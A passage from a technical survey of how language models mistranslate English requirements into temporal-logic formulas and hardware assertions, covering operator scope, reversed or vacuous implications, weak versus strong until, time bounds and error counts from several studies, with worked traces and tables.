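The stronger basis for the conclusion is Danso and colleagues' own reading of the wrong outputs. They report that models frequently turned phrases such as "after the last state in which x1 holds" into formulas with a different scope. They don't print any of these formulas, in the main text or the appendix, but a constructed example shows how the phrase could cause trouble. If the requirement is "after the last state in which a holds, b always holds", and there is a last such state, a correct formula is F(a ∧ X G(¬a ∧ b)). The simpler G(a → X G b) requires b to hold in every state after the first a instead. On the trace {a}, {a}, {b}, …, the correct formula is true and the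 simpler one is false.

Danso and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements, which cover matters such as how long a login session stays valid and when users have to authenticate again. They tested it both with the propositions supplied and with the model choosing its own, and again named scope as the dominant source of error. They didn't count errors by type here either, although with the propositions supplied, each prompt probably left only 13 to 20 wrong formulas to sort. Without such a count, nobody can estimate how many errors a scope check would remove.

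Two other results support the broader claim that models find the pieces of a formula more easily than they assemble them. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o 112 aerospace requirements with no worked examples. It found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but got only 49 formulas right. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that Codex could translate and Bloom could not, and gave Bloom Codex's phrase-by-phrase translations. Bloom then solved four of the 11, including the sentence with (G(a → F b)) → G F c. Both results involve old models, and neither separates scope errors from other errors. A formula can have all the right propositions and still lack an operator, as another of GPT-4o's printed failures does.

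### Misunderstanding or missing parentheses

A model may also group the sentence correctly but lose the grouping when it writes the formula. By the usual precedence rules, G a → b U c means (G a) → (b U c), so a model that omits one pair of parentheses produces the same wrong formula as a model that grouped the sentence incorrectly. Danso and colleagues note that parsing typically catches minor slips with parentheses. It catches an unmatched parenthesis but not a missing pair, because the formula is still well formed without the pair.

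The grammar in their detailed prompt allows G before any formula and → between any two formulas but sets no precedence, so G a → b can be parsed as either (G a) → b or G (a → b).

Verification tools differ in how they group strings such as G a U b. In TuLiP's *Class Parser*, part of a toolbox for building controllers, until binds more tightly than G, so the string means G(a U b) rather than the textbook (G a) U b. On the trace {b}, {}, {}, …, the textbook reading is true because b holds at the first step, while G(a U b) is false because b never holds again. A model that follows one convention correctly could still get the wrong result from a tool that follows the other.

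Danso and colleagues' Python prompt offers a way to separate the two causes. Leaving out the wrappers around the propositions, the two groupings in Python are

- Always(LImplies(a, Until(b, c)))
- LImplies(Always(a), Until(b, c))

Each operator's arguments are in its own parentheses in this notation, so a model can't get precedence wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro still got nearly four in ten of the comparable formulas wrong. Missing parentheses can't explain those failures, though some will not be scope errors.

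Two models were tested with both the detailed text prompt and the Python prompt. The share of equivalent formulas rose from 57% with text to 63% with Python for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 45% to 47% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures pool the detailed counts and exclude formulas that NuSMV could not compare. Lost parentheses probably account for at most a small part of the errors, since the gains are small and could partly come from the program in the Python prompt that defines what each operator means. However, the counts for both models show signs of a data-processing fault, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

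### The unparenthesised examples in nl2spec

Models learn a format from the examples in a prompt, so a faulty example could teach them to omit parentheses. Cosler and colleagues' basic prompt, as printed, translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" as "G a -> c U b". By textbook precedence, this means (G a) → (c U b), which is the first error in this section. The intended formula is clearly G(a → (c U b)), because the explanation next to the example builds the conditional first and then adds "Globally". Ma and colleagues give that formula for almost the same sentence.

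A convention in which G covers everything to its right seems unlikely, because Cosler and colleagues use parentheses for this purpose in the rest of the paper. They also cite whitemech's *LTLf2DFA* as the parser that reads the model's output. The parser's introduction gives the example G(a -> X b), where the parentheses would be unnecessary if G took the widest possible scope. The introduction has no precedence table, however, so this is only indirect evidence.

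A printing fault is a better explanation. The full version of the paper prints four prompts, and none contains a round parenthesis. One, for signal temporal logic, includes "absx[t]" and "fx1[t]", where a function has evidently lost the parentheses around its argument. The symbol for "or" is missing too, even from the passage that tells the model how to write it. The conference version prints the basic prompt the same way, but Cosler and colleagues' table of example formulas on a nearby page keeps its parentheses.

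The reported outputs also suggest that Codex was shown parentheses, or at least that their absence didn't cause errors of scope. It mistranslated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which has the wrong connective but gives G the right scope. If the parser follows the usual precedence, Codex must have written those parentheses.

The missing parentheses are therefore probably a printing error and not a flaw in the experiment. The two published versions aren't enough to settle this, but the prompt files distributed with the tool would be. In either case, anyone who copies the prompt from the paper will give a model wrong examples.

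### Sentences with two legitimate scopes

Some English sentences allow more than one scope for a temporal operator. Cosler and colleagues describe a system in which, "globally", two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". They accept G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a) as the correct translation. With G, the two grants may coincide only at steps where permission holds, and permission must recur forever. Without G, the restriction ends permanently the first time permission holds. On the trace {a}, {g0, g1}, {}, …, the version with G is false and the version without it is true. "Globally" favours the version with G, but "until it is allowed" sounds more like the version without it.

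The sentence with "or always c holds" has a similar problem. A reader could take its last clause as an alternative to the entire conditional, which gives (b → X(c U a)) ∨ G c. Ma and colleagues also put G in front of their formula for a close variant of this sentence, so they read its "if" as "whenever", unlike the nl2spec expert.

Translating "whenever a holds, b holds until c does" as (G a) → (b U c) is a clear error, because "whenever a holds" can't mean "if a holds at every step".

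## Conditional requirements: wrong, reversed and vacuous implications

The conditional in a formula can be wrong even when every temporal operator has the right scope. English expresses conditions with words such as "if", "whenever", "only if", "unless", "except" and "every", while LTL formulas usually express all of them with →. A model may use a different connective or put the condition on the wrong side of the arrow. It may also write a plausible implication that doesn't constrain the cases the requirement was meant to rule out.

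### "And" in place of "if"

In the simplest example, Codex translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b) instead of G(a → b). The trace {}, {}, …, in which neither a nor b ever holds, satisfies G(a → b) but violates G(a ∧ b). If a means that a lift is moving and b means that its doors are closed, G(a → b) requires the doors to be closed whenever the lift is moving, but G(a ∧ b) requires the lift to move forever with its doors closed.

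The wrong formula is stronger than the intended one, and a model checker would probably expose it with a counterexample where a lift stands harmlessly at a floor. If a is an input that the controller can't influence, no controller can satisfy G(a ∧ b), and a synthesis tool would report this.

The words "as well" probably caused the error. Codex used an implication for two other benchmark sentences that begin with "whenever", including "Whenever a is enabled, b is enabled three steps later." Cosler and colleagues' prompt links → to "if x then y" and to "followed by". The mistranslated sentence contains neither phrase, and "as well" often means "and also". The researchers didn't test other wordings, so this is a guess based on three sentences.

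The error seems rare in newer models. Newcomb and Ochoa don't count it separately, but they attributed only six faults in their 450 formulas to incorrectly used operators, a category that would probably include it.

### "If" and "only if"

Let c mean that somebody has entered the correct code and d that a door opens. "The door opens if the code is correct" translates to G(c → d). Adding "only" reverses the arrow, so "The door opens only if the code is correct" translates to G(d → c), because the requirement rules out opening without the correct code.

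| Trace | G(c → d), "if" | G(d → c), "only if" |
|---|---|---|
| {c, d}, {}, {}, … | true | true |
| {c}, {}, {}, … | false | true |
| {d}, {}, {}, … | true | false |

Neither formula implies the other. Reading "only if" as "if" is the more dangerous mistake for a security requirement, because a door that opens for everybody satisfies G(c → d).

Word order does not reliably show the direction of an implication. In "only if the code is correct does the door open", the condition comes first but still belongs on the right of the arrow, giving G(d → c). "The door stays shut unless the code is correct" becomes G(¬c → ¬d), which is equivalent. Swapping the two sides of an implication preserves its meaning if both are also negated, but not otherwise.

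"Only if" is harder to translate when the condition concerns an earlier event. One benchmark sentence in Cosler and colleagues' extended prompt says that a can happen only if b has happened before. The formula given for it, ¬a U b, has the right direction, since a must wait for b, but it differs from the English in two ways. On the trace {}, {}, …, the requirement is met because a never happens, but the formula is false because U requires b to occur eventually. On the trace {a, b}, {}, …, the requirement is violated because b has not happened before a, but the formula is true because b holds at the first step. The formula ¬a W (b ∧ ¬a) avoids both problems.

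The same benchmark includes "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", with the reference (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)). With the letters renamed, this is equivalent to the corrected formula. The benchmark therefore gives non-equivalent references for two sentences with nearly the same meaning, and a model that imitated the prompt's example would get the other sentence wrong.

### An exception moved into the antecedent

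The best-documented implication error comes from the sixth of Newcomb and Ochoa's 15 requirements. It says that manual override is allowed except during EMCON and HERO conditions. These are military terms: EMCON is emission control, which restricts transmissions, and HERO stands for hazards of electromagnetic radiation to ordnance. GPT 5-mini translated the requirement as

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

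where a means that automatic mode selection is active, e that EMCON is active, h that HERO is active and p that manual override is permitted. When e or h is true, the antecedent is false, so the implication holds whatever p is. The formula therefore never forbids the override. A system that permits it throughout EMCON satisfies the formula.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe the error as an implication in the wrong direction, and report that it was common across models for this requirement. Leaving out a and X for a moment, two claims are possible:

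- G((¬e ∧ ¬h) → p): override is permitted *if* neither condition holds.
- G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)): override is permitted *only if* neither condition holds.

"Except" normally conveys both the "if" and the "only if" claim, just as "everyone except Ann came" implies that Ann did not. The "only if" claim is equivalent to the prohibition G((e ∨ h) → ¬p), which is presumably the main reason for the requirement. GPT 5-mini's formula contains only a version of the "if" claim.

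The X creates another problem, which Newcomb and Ochoa don't discuss. It requires permission one step after every step at which automatic selection is active and neither condition holds, even if EMCON has begun by then. A system that withdraws permission as soon as EMCON begins would violate the formula. One repair is

G(a → (p ↔ ¬(e ∨ h)))

where ↔ is true when both sides have the same truth value. In English, while automatic selection is active, override is permitted exactly when neither condition holds. The table compares the two formulas.

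| Trace | Behaviour | Repaired formula | GPT 5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, p}, {a, p}, … | permitted, no conditions active | true | true |
| {a, e, p}, {a, e, p}, … | permitted throughout EMCON | false | true |
| {a, p}, {a, e}, {a, e}, … | permission ends when EMCON begins | true | false |
| {a}, {a}, … | never permitted, no conditions active | false | false |

Newcomb and Ochoa's prompt did not allow ↔, and they treated its one appearance as a real fault. Without it, the repair needs two implications:

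G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p) ∧ G((a ∧ (e ∨ h)) → ¬p)

Adding the prohibition to GPT 5-mini's formula would not work. If automatic selection stays active and EMCON begins immediately after a step with neither condition, X p requires permission at the same step where the prohibition forbids it. If the designers want to give the system one step to react, X has to apply to both the permission and the prohibition, as in G(a → (X p ↔ ¬(e ∨ h))).

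The repair also resolves an ambiguity in the English. "Except during EMCON and HERO conditions" could mean that override is forbidden only when both conditions hold, in which case ∧ should replace ∨. GPT 5-mini treats either condition as enough to forbid override, as do Newcomb and Ochoa, and this seems the more natural reading.

Six models each translated this requirement five times, and only five of the 30 translations were correct. Averaged over the models, pass@1 was 0.17, pass@3 was 0.27 and pass@5 was 0.33. These figures are possible only if one model succeeded four times, another succeeded once, and the other four never did.

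### Why permission is hard to state

Part of the difficulty lies in LTL itself. In the formulas above, p means "override is permitted", which treats permission as a signal inside the system. If the design has such a signal, LTL can describe when it should be on. Otherwise, the natural proposition is o, "an override occurs". The prohibition is easy to write as G((e ∨ h) → ¬o), but the permission is not. G((¬e ∧ ¬h) → o) forces an override at every step where neither condition holds. Leaving that formula out allows overrides but doesn't guarantee that they are possible, so a system with a disconnected override button would still satisfy the specification.

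No LTL formula over these propositions can express the missing guarantee. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. Suppose a system lets the operator override whenever neither condition holds, and then somebody disconnects the override button. Every trace of the disconnected system is also a trace of the original, one in which the operator never presses the button. The disconnected system therefore satisfies every LTL formula that the original satisfies. A formula that expressed the guarantee would have to hold for the original system and fail for the disconnected one, which is impossible.

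CTL can state this permission because its formulas can refer to possible futures. The formula AG((¬e ∧ ¬h) → EX o) means that from every reachable state with neither condition active, at least one possible next state has an override. An engineer who must use LTL can add a proposition r for "the operator requests an override" and write G((r ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → o). This replaces the permission with a duty to respond to requests.

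Newcomb and Ochoa found that requirements about permission and exclusion were often harder for the models than their length suggested. The only other requirement with a pass@1 below 0.4 is also about permission, specifically who may talk during a call.

### Implications under "eventually"

"Whenever a holds, b holds" needs an implication, G(a → b), while "at some point a and b hold together" needs a conjunction, F(a ∧ b). Ordinary logic has the same pattern. "All dogs bark" means that anything that is a dog barks, which is a conditional, while "some dogs bark" means that something is a dog and barks.

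Writing F(a → b) for "at some point a and b hold together" produces a very weak formula. Any step where a is false satisfies it, so it is true on the trace {}, {}, …. It is equivalent to (F ¬a) ∨ (F b), so the only traces that violate it are those where a holds at every step and b never does. Such traces almost never occur when a is an occasional event, like an alarm.

A misplaced F can produce the same formula from a different sentence. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve eventually closes" should be G(a → F b). If the translator writes F(a → b) instead, the trace {a}, {}, {}, … satisfies the formula although the valve never closes. These examples are illustrations, and neither Newcomb and Ochoa nor Cosler and colleagues print a model output of the form F(a → b), so there is less evidence for this error than for the one in requirement 6.

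### A definition of vacuity

Model-checking researchers use a broader notion than vacuous truth, called vacuity, which applies to any formula and depends on the system. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes a property as vacuous if it holds in a system and would still hold if it were made stronger. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the idea to more expressive ones. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) begins by noting that model checkers support a negative answer with a counterexample, but most give no comparable evidence for a positive one.

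*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates the formal definition from this earlier work. A system M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and some subformula ψ of φ does not affect φ in M. To test whether ψ has an effect, a tool replaces it with "true", then with "false", and checks both versions of φ. If M satisfies both versions or neither, ψ has no effect. This test is reliable when ψ occurs only once. Subformulas that occur several times can be much harder to check.

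The formula G(r → F g), "every request is eventually granted", holds vacuously in a system that never receives requests, because F g has no effect on the result. Replacing F g with "true" gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives G(r → false), which is equivalent to G ¬r, "there is never a request", and this also holds in such a system.

If the system does receive requests, G ¬r fails, and the counterexample is a trace that contains a request. Because the system satisfies the original formula, the trace must also contain the grant that follows. Kupferman and Vardi call such a trace an interesting witness, and it gives the engineer an example of the system meeting the requirement.

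The definition also covers cases where the antecedent is often true. Suppose a system issues a grant every second, whether or not anyone has asked. Replacing r with "true" gives G F g, which holds, and replacing it with "false" gives a formula that always holds. So r has no effect and the formula is vacuous, although the system grants every request. This may be a fault or a good design. In Beer and colleagues' experience, vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem.

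### What a translation alone can show

Vacuity in this sense depends on a system, but a translation experiment usually has only a sentence and a formula. Other faults are visible without a system.

A formula may be true of every trace. For example, the obvious translation of "every heartbeat is eventually followed by another heartbeat" is G(h → F h). But F includes the present step, so each heartbeat satisfies F h by itself. The formula therefore allows every trace, including {h}, {}, {}, …, where the heart beats once and stops. The intended formula is G(h → X F h).

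A formula may also contain a part that has no effect in any system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008) treats this as a fault of the specification itself. In essence, a specification is inherently vacuous if removing or simplifying part of it gives an equivalent one. The formula F(b → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b))), one of the scope errors discussed earlier, is an example because it is equivalent to F ¬b, which does not depend on a. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (2020) tests whether any trace satisfies certain formulas to detect such faults automatically in a fragment of LTL used for synthesis.

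A formula can be too weak even if every proposition in it affects its truth value and some traces violate it. F(a → b) is an example. Its only fault is that it doesn't express the requirement, and a tool can't detect that without some record of what the engineer meant.

| Fault | Example | Needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| True of every trace | G(h → F h) | the formula |
| Inherently vacuous | F(b → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b))) | the formula |
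| Vacuous in a given system | G(alarm → X closed), if the alarm never sounds | the formula and the system |
| Too weak | G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p) | the formula and the intended meaning |

These faults can overlap. GPT 5-mini's formula for requirement 6 is too weak, and whether it is also vacuous depends on the system. If a system always permits the override, replacing e with "true" or "false" makes no difference, so the formula holds vacuously. A tool that tests every subformula would flag this, but a simpler tool that checks only whether the antecedent is ever true would not.

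Now suppose the system does withdraw permission, but always ten steps after EMCON or HERO begins or automatic selection ends. If these periods last long enough for the withdrawal to take effect, every part of the formula affects the result, so even the thorough vacuity check finds no problem. Yet override remains permitted for the first ten steps of every EMCON period. Passing a vacuity check is therefore not evidence that a translation is strong enough.

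A correct translation such as G(alarm → X closed) can still pass vacuously if somebody forgot to connect the alarm. A vacuous result can come from a mistake in the formula, the system or the assumptions about its environment, so vacuous results shouldn't all be counted as translation errors.

Hardware researchers also look for weak assertions by putting deliberate faults into a design and checking whether the assertions still pass. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, did this with assertions that GPT 5.4 wrote for seven designs, using 20 faults per round. When some faults went undetected, the model could revise its assertions. In the best round for each design, the assertions detected between 90% and 100% of the usable faults in six designs but only 36.8% in the seventh, a memory controller.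 Many of the controller's faults had no visible effect within the number of steps the tool explored, so its low score may not reflect the quality of the assertions. GPT 5.4 also saw the design's code when writing them, so the task differs from translating English alone. The study doesn't report how many assertions were vacuous.

### How often model-written hardware assertions are vacuous

Two studies give counts for SystemVerilog assertions. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) examined the output of SANGAM and AssertionForge, two tools that use language models to write assertions from a hardware specification. They tested both on i2c, a serial bus controller, and GA_68, a benchmark design. Ankireddy and colleagues tested their own tool, LASA, with GPT-4o on eight designs.

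| Study | Tool and design | Vacuous | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali and Karfa | SANGAM, i2c | 72 | 245 | 29% |
| Mali and Karfa | AssertionForge, i2c | 58 | 256 | 23% |
| Mali and Karfa | SANGAM, GA_68 | 39 | 180 | 22% |
| Mali and Karfa | AssertionForge, GA_68 | 75 | 224 | 33% |
| Ankireddy and colleagues | LASA, eight designs | 20 | 377 | 5% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts. Mali and Karfa report 35.88% for AssertionForge on GA_68, which doesn't match their count of 75 out of 224.

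Their four results add up to 244 vacuous assertions out of 905, or 27%. The 905 include every assertion the tools generated, even those that failed or could not run. Only assertions that pass can be vacuous, so the vacuous share of passing assertions is at least as high and could be much higher. In a separate test on a serial-port design, only 107 of SANGAM's 276 assertions and 27 of AssertionForge's 253 passed.

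Unlike AssertionForge, SANGAM revises its assertions using feedback from the verification tool. It had a higher share of vacuous assertions than AssertionForge on i2c and a lower share on GA_68. These results don't clearly show that such feedback encourages vacuity, although it might be expected to, because a vacuous assertion passes easily.

Mali and Karfa mainly blame mismatched signal names. The specification may use a name that doesn't exist in the design, and if an assertion's antecedent depends on that name, it may never become true. In another test, they had a language model write 20 assertions for a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers, and four of these used a signal called tmp that the design lacked. One has the form

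tmp → (the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value)

The consequent is false for every input, so the assertion can hold only if tmp is never true. The assertion's label begins with "vacuous_wrong_sum", which suggests that somebody wrote it to illustrate the problem. The explanation also depends on how the verification tool treats unknown names, because a tool that let tmp be either true or false would find a counterexample immediately.

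The lower figure, 5% from Ankireddy and colleagues, is less reliable. Their tool generated 450 properties, of which they judged 377 relevant and correct, and 357 of these passed a vacuity check. For individual designs, the rejected share ranged from 3% to 8%. But the published prompts show that the language model did the checking, by judging each property against nine theorems about vacuity. Only one of the nine directly tests whether part of a property has an effect. Several others state how much time or memory a computation needs, which a property can neither satisfy nor violate. The 5% is therefore the share that the model called vacuous, and the true share is unknown.

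One of Ankireddy and colleagues' own examples shows why the model could not have determined from the property alone whether it was vacuous. The assertion requires a counter to decrease by one at the next step whenever it is above 1. They call this potentially vacuous because it would hold trivially if the counter were stuck at 0 or 1. Whether the counter is stuck depends on the circuit, and establishing that takes a verification tool.

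These figures don't show that models write more vacuous assertions than people do. Beer and colleagues estimated a vacuity rate of about 20% for the first verification runs of new hardware designs, which is close to Mali and Karfa's lowest figure, although the designs and counting methods differed.

The figures also can't be applied to translation from English into LTL. When researchers supply the propositions, as Danso and colleagues did in their main test, the model is unlikely to invent a name that the system lacks, which removes the main cause of vacuity that Mali and Karfa describe. No vacuity rate for English-to-LTL translation was found, although one may exist. Measuring it would require pairing each sentence with a system to check, but most translation studies compare formulas only with a reference or an expert's judgement.

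The nearest available figure is Newcomb and Ochoa's count of 23 formulas, about 5% of their 450, that can be true when the requirement is violated. That description fits any formula that is too weak, with or without an implication. They don't break the count down by requirement, but most of the 23 could come from requirement 6, a single sentence about manual override. It alone produced 25 wrong formulas, and they describe its recurring fault in almost the same words as they describe the 23.

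## Missing or substituted operators, lost clauses and badly chosen propositions

A formula whose implications run in the right direction can still lack an operator or use a related one with a different meaning. It can also leave out part of the requirement or use propositions that don't match anything in the system.

### A missing "eventually"

Ma and colleagues print a good example in their aerospace study of December 2025. The requirement lists four kinds of navigation computation and says that in "inertial navigation valid mode" the output "will be set to" one of them. Let v mean that the mode is active and o that the output is one of the four. In simplified form, the two formulas are:

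- Reference: G(v → F o)
- GPT-4o: G(v → o)

On the trace {v}, {o}, {}, …, the reference formula is true, but GPT-4o's formula is false because o does not yet hold at the first step. Ma and colleagues explain that the system may need time to choose a computation, so a correct system could fail GPT-4o's stronger formula.

The reference also has a weakness, because it is true on the trace {v}, {}, {o}, {}, …, where the mode ends before the system sets the output. The English can also be read as GPT-4o read it, with the four computations being simply the permitted outputs while the mode is active.

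Omitting F makes this formula stronger because F is in the consequent, but omitting it from an antecedent can make a formula weaker. The nl2spec sentence "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand" has the reference formula (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)). Without F, the formula only forbids b at the first step. On the trace {}, {b}, {}, …, the reference formula is false because a never holds before b, but the shortened formula is true.

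### "Always" in place of "eventually"

Danso and colleagues report that models occasionally replaced G with F, or F with G, but they don't say how often. Suppose h means that a robot hits a wall. "The robot never hits a wall" is G ¬h, while F ¬h requires only one step without a collision. The trace {}, {h}, {}, … therefore satisfies F ¬h but violates G ¬h.

A model can make this mistake without writing F. If it puts the negation outside G, it gets ¬G h, "the robot does not always hit a wall", which is equivalent to F ¬h.

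The opposite swap is easier to notice. If d means that the robot is at its dock, "the robot eventually reaches the dock" is F d. G d instead requires the robot to be there from the first step onwards, so a model checker would print a counterexample in which the robot is still on its way.

### "Unless" and "until"

In the other example that Ma and colleagues print, about two inertial modules, GPT-4o translated "unless" as a plain negation, while the reference formula uses U ("until"). Whether this is a mistake depends on the rest of the requirement.

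The table compares three translations of "the door stays locked unless somebody enters the code", where l means "the door is locked" and c means "somebody enters the code".

| Trace | G(¬c → l), plain negation | l W c, weak until | l U c, strong until |
|---|---|---|---|
| {l}, {l}, … | true | true | false |
| {l}, {c}, {}, … | false | true | true |
| {l}, {c}, {l}, … | true | true | true |
| {l}, {}, {c}, … | false | false | false |

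With plain negation, the door has to lock again as soon as nobody is entering the code. With weak until, the door never has to lock again after one correct code. Strong until also requires somebody to enter the code eventually, which the English does not.

Under G, the weak until is equivalent to a plain negation: G(l W c) means the same as G(¬c → l). If l or c holds at every step, then from any step onwards l holds until the next c, or forever if c never holds. Conversely, l W c can hold at a step only if l or c holds there. A model can therefore safely translate "unless" as a negation when the rule starts afresh at every step. The aerospace requirement is different because it has a trigger, dual mode, which may end before either exception occurs.

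Ma and colleagues also blame accumulating errors. They say GPT-4o left an implication out of the first part of its formula, which caused errors in the rest. But the printed formula does contain an implication, and a finished formula can't show whether one mistake caused the next.

Models get little help in choosing between strong until (U) and weak until (W). Danso and colleagues' prompts list U but not W, so a model has to detect that the end condition may never occur and then write (p U q) ∨ G p. In their paper, Newcomb and Ochoa explain a U b as meaning that a is true "at least until b becomes true", which describes weak until equally well.

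Reference formulas often contain the same substitution of strong until for weak until. Ma and colleagues give "it must remain red until it turns yellow" as a typical academic example, with the formula G(red → red U yellow). A light that stays red forever violates this formula but arguably satisfies the sentence. A model that wrote weak until would get no credit.

The choice matters most in synthesis. If c is an input, no controller can satisfy l U c, because a controller can't force anybody to enter a code.

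### "Release"

The release formula a R b is equivalent to b W (a ∧ b), so b must still hold at the step where a first holds. The event that ends the obligation is the first operand in a release formula but the second in an until formula, so a translator can easily swap the operands.

It is also easy to miss that a R b requires b to hold at the step where a first holds, while b W a does not. The trace {b}, {a}, {}, … therefore satisfies b W a but violates a R b. The release operator also allows b to continue after a occurs, although "release" in everyday English suggests that b ends then. For example, {a, b}, {b}, {b}, … satisfies a R b.

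The error counts in this section do not list release or weak until separately, so it is unclear how often models get them wrong.

### The 112 aerospace requirements

Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that manages propulsion. On average, the requirements were almost three times as long as sentences in academic benchmarks. About 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% in the benchmarks. Two annotators translated each requirement independently and settled disagreements with other experts. A model's formula counted as correct only if two experts agreed it was equivalent to the reference.

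Req2LTL's developers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, with a plain request and with four translation tools, including their own.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no examples | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| NL2LTL | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| nl2spec | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| NL2TL | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 86.6% |

GPT-4o got 49 requirements right with the plain request and 99 with Req2LTL. In Req2LTL, the model first identifies the overall scope of the requirement, then splits the rest into smaller and smaller parts until it reaches atomic propositions. A program checks the resulting tree and converts it into LTL by fixed rules, so the model doesn't write the formula itself. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 65.2% without the tree format, and to 58.9% with the tree but no step-by-step splitting.

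The comparison with the plain request favours Req2LTL because its prompt includes a few examples written for the task. The plain request gave GPT-4o no indication that "will be set" should be translated with F. Some of Req2LTL's improvement could therefore come from learning the annotators' conventions from the examples.

Ma and colleagues sorted the wrong formulas into five types. For the plain request and NL2TL, misread timing and lost nesting each made up nearly half of the errors. Ma and colleagues attribute all of Req2LTL's remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete requirements, but their example could equally count as misread timing. In it, a system must start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command, and Req2LTL translated this with F where they wanted X.

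The next operator, X, isn't clearly right either. Let w mean that the command arrives and h mean that the adjustment function is on. The trace {w, h}, {}, … violates G(w → X h), although the system responded at once. LTL has no operator for "as soon as possible", so an engineer has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

### Time limits

LTL can express explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, if every step lasts a fixed time. With one-second steps, "b within two seconds" is b ∨ X b ∨ X X b. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with such limits because they considered them beyond LTL. Signal temporal logic (STL) is more convenient for these requirements because its operators include time bounds. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines F[m,n] p to mean that p holds at some point between m and n time units from now, and G[m,n] p to mean that p holds throughout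 that period.

| English | Formula | b only at second 3 | b only at second 5 | b from second 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b within five seconds | F[0,5] b | true | true | true |
| b exactly five seconds from now | F[5,5] b | false | true | true |
| b for the next five seconds | G[0,5] b | false | false | true |

A model that translates "within" as "exactly after" produces a formula that is too strong, so a system that responds early would fail it. "Exactly five seconds from now" is itself ambiguous about whether b may also happen earlier. If it may not, the formula also needs G[0,4] ¬b, assuming one-second steps.

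The numbers can be wrong even if the operator is right. One of Ye and colleagues' formulas is F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89). The values are half an hour in seconds, 10,000 feet in metres and 200 knots in metres per second. A model that copied "30" from "within 30 minutes" would allow only 30 seconds. About 73% of the 28,880 sentence-formula pairs in their benchmark need some calculation.

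It is unclear how often models confuse "within" with "exactly after". Ye and colleagues' looser accuracy measure hides all time bounds before comparing formulas, so it can't distinguish F[0,5] b from F[5,5] b. Their stricter measure would detect the difference but doesn't separate this error from others.

### Faults in 450 formulas

The most detailed count of errors comes from the 450 formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa graded by hand. Some formulas had several faults.

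| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Badly formed proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |
| Proposition worded negatively | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement does not contain | 7 |
| Operator used incorrectly | 6 |
| Incorrect syntax | 2 |

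Lost clauses (32) and badly formed propositions (29) were more common than missing temporal operators (18) or misused operators (6). The three kinds of proposition fault account for 49 of the 137 faults, more than a third. Correcting every temporal operator in these formulas would still leave many of them wrong by Newcomb and Ochoa's standard.

The ranking depends heavily on one sentence, requirement 8, which accounts for 22 of the wrong formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa say that the usual fault in these formulas is a lost clause. If all 22 had this fault, the other 14 requirements produced only 10 of the 32 lost clauses, fewer than the 18 missing operators.

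### Half of a requirement

Requirement 8 says that only the user who started a call can talk, and that "other users can only listen". Consider one user who stays in the call throughout. Let i mean that this user started the call, t that the user can talk and l that the user can listen. One way to write the requirement is

G((t ↔ i) ∧ (¬i → (l ∧ ¬t)))

The first half is that the user can talk if and only if they started the call, and the second is that anybody else can listen but not talk. Newcomb and Ochoa report that models often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Their paper doesn't print the formulas, so the table uses the two halves as illustrations.

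| Trace | Behaviour | Both halves | Speaker half only | Listener half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {i, t}, {i, t}, … | caller can talk | true | true | true |
| {l}, {l}, … | other user can only listen | true | true | true |
| {}, {}, … | other user can't even listen | false | true | false |
| {i}, {i}, … | caller can't talk | false | false | true |
| {t, l}, {t, l}, … | other user can talk | false | false | false |

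Dropping either half weakens the formula. Keeping both stops other users from talking, provided the model translates "only" correctly. If it writes the speaker half as G(i → t), which means "the caller can talk", the formula also holds on the last trace, and everybody may talk.

LTL has no quantifier to express "every other user", so a call with five participants needs five copies of the formula, each with its own propositions. The model has to infer this from one short sentence.

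Eight of the 30 translations were correct, so the sentence can be translated. The published pass@k scores imply that one model succeeded all five times, one succeeded twice, one succeeded once and the other three never did.

### Propositions that hide logic

An atomic proposition should describe a single fact that the system can check at each step. If a model defines p as "every request is eventually granted" and writes G p, the formula is well formed, but all the logic is inside p, where a verification tool can't analyse it.

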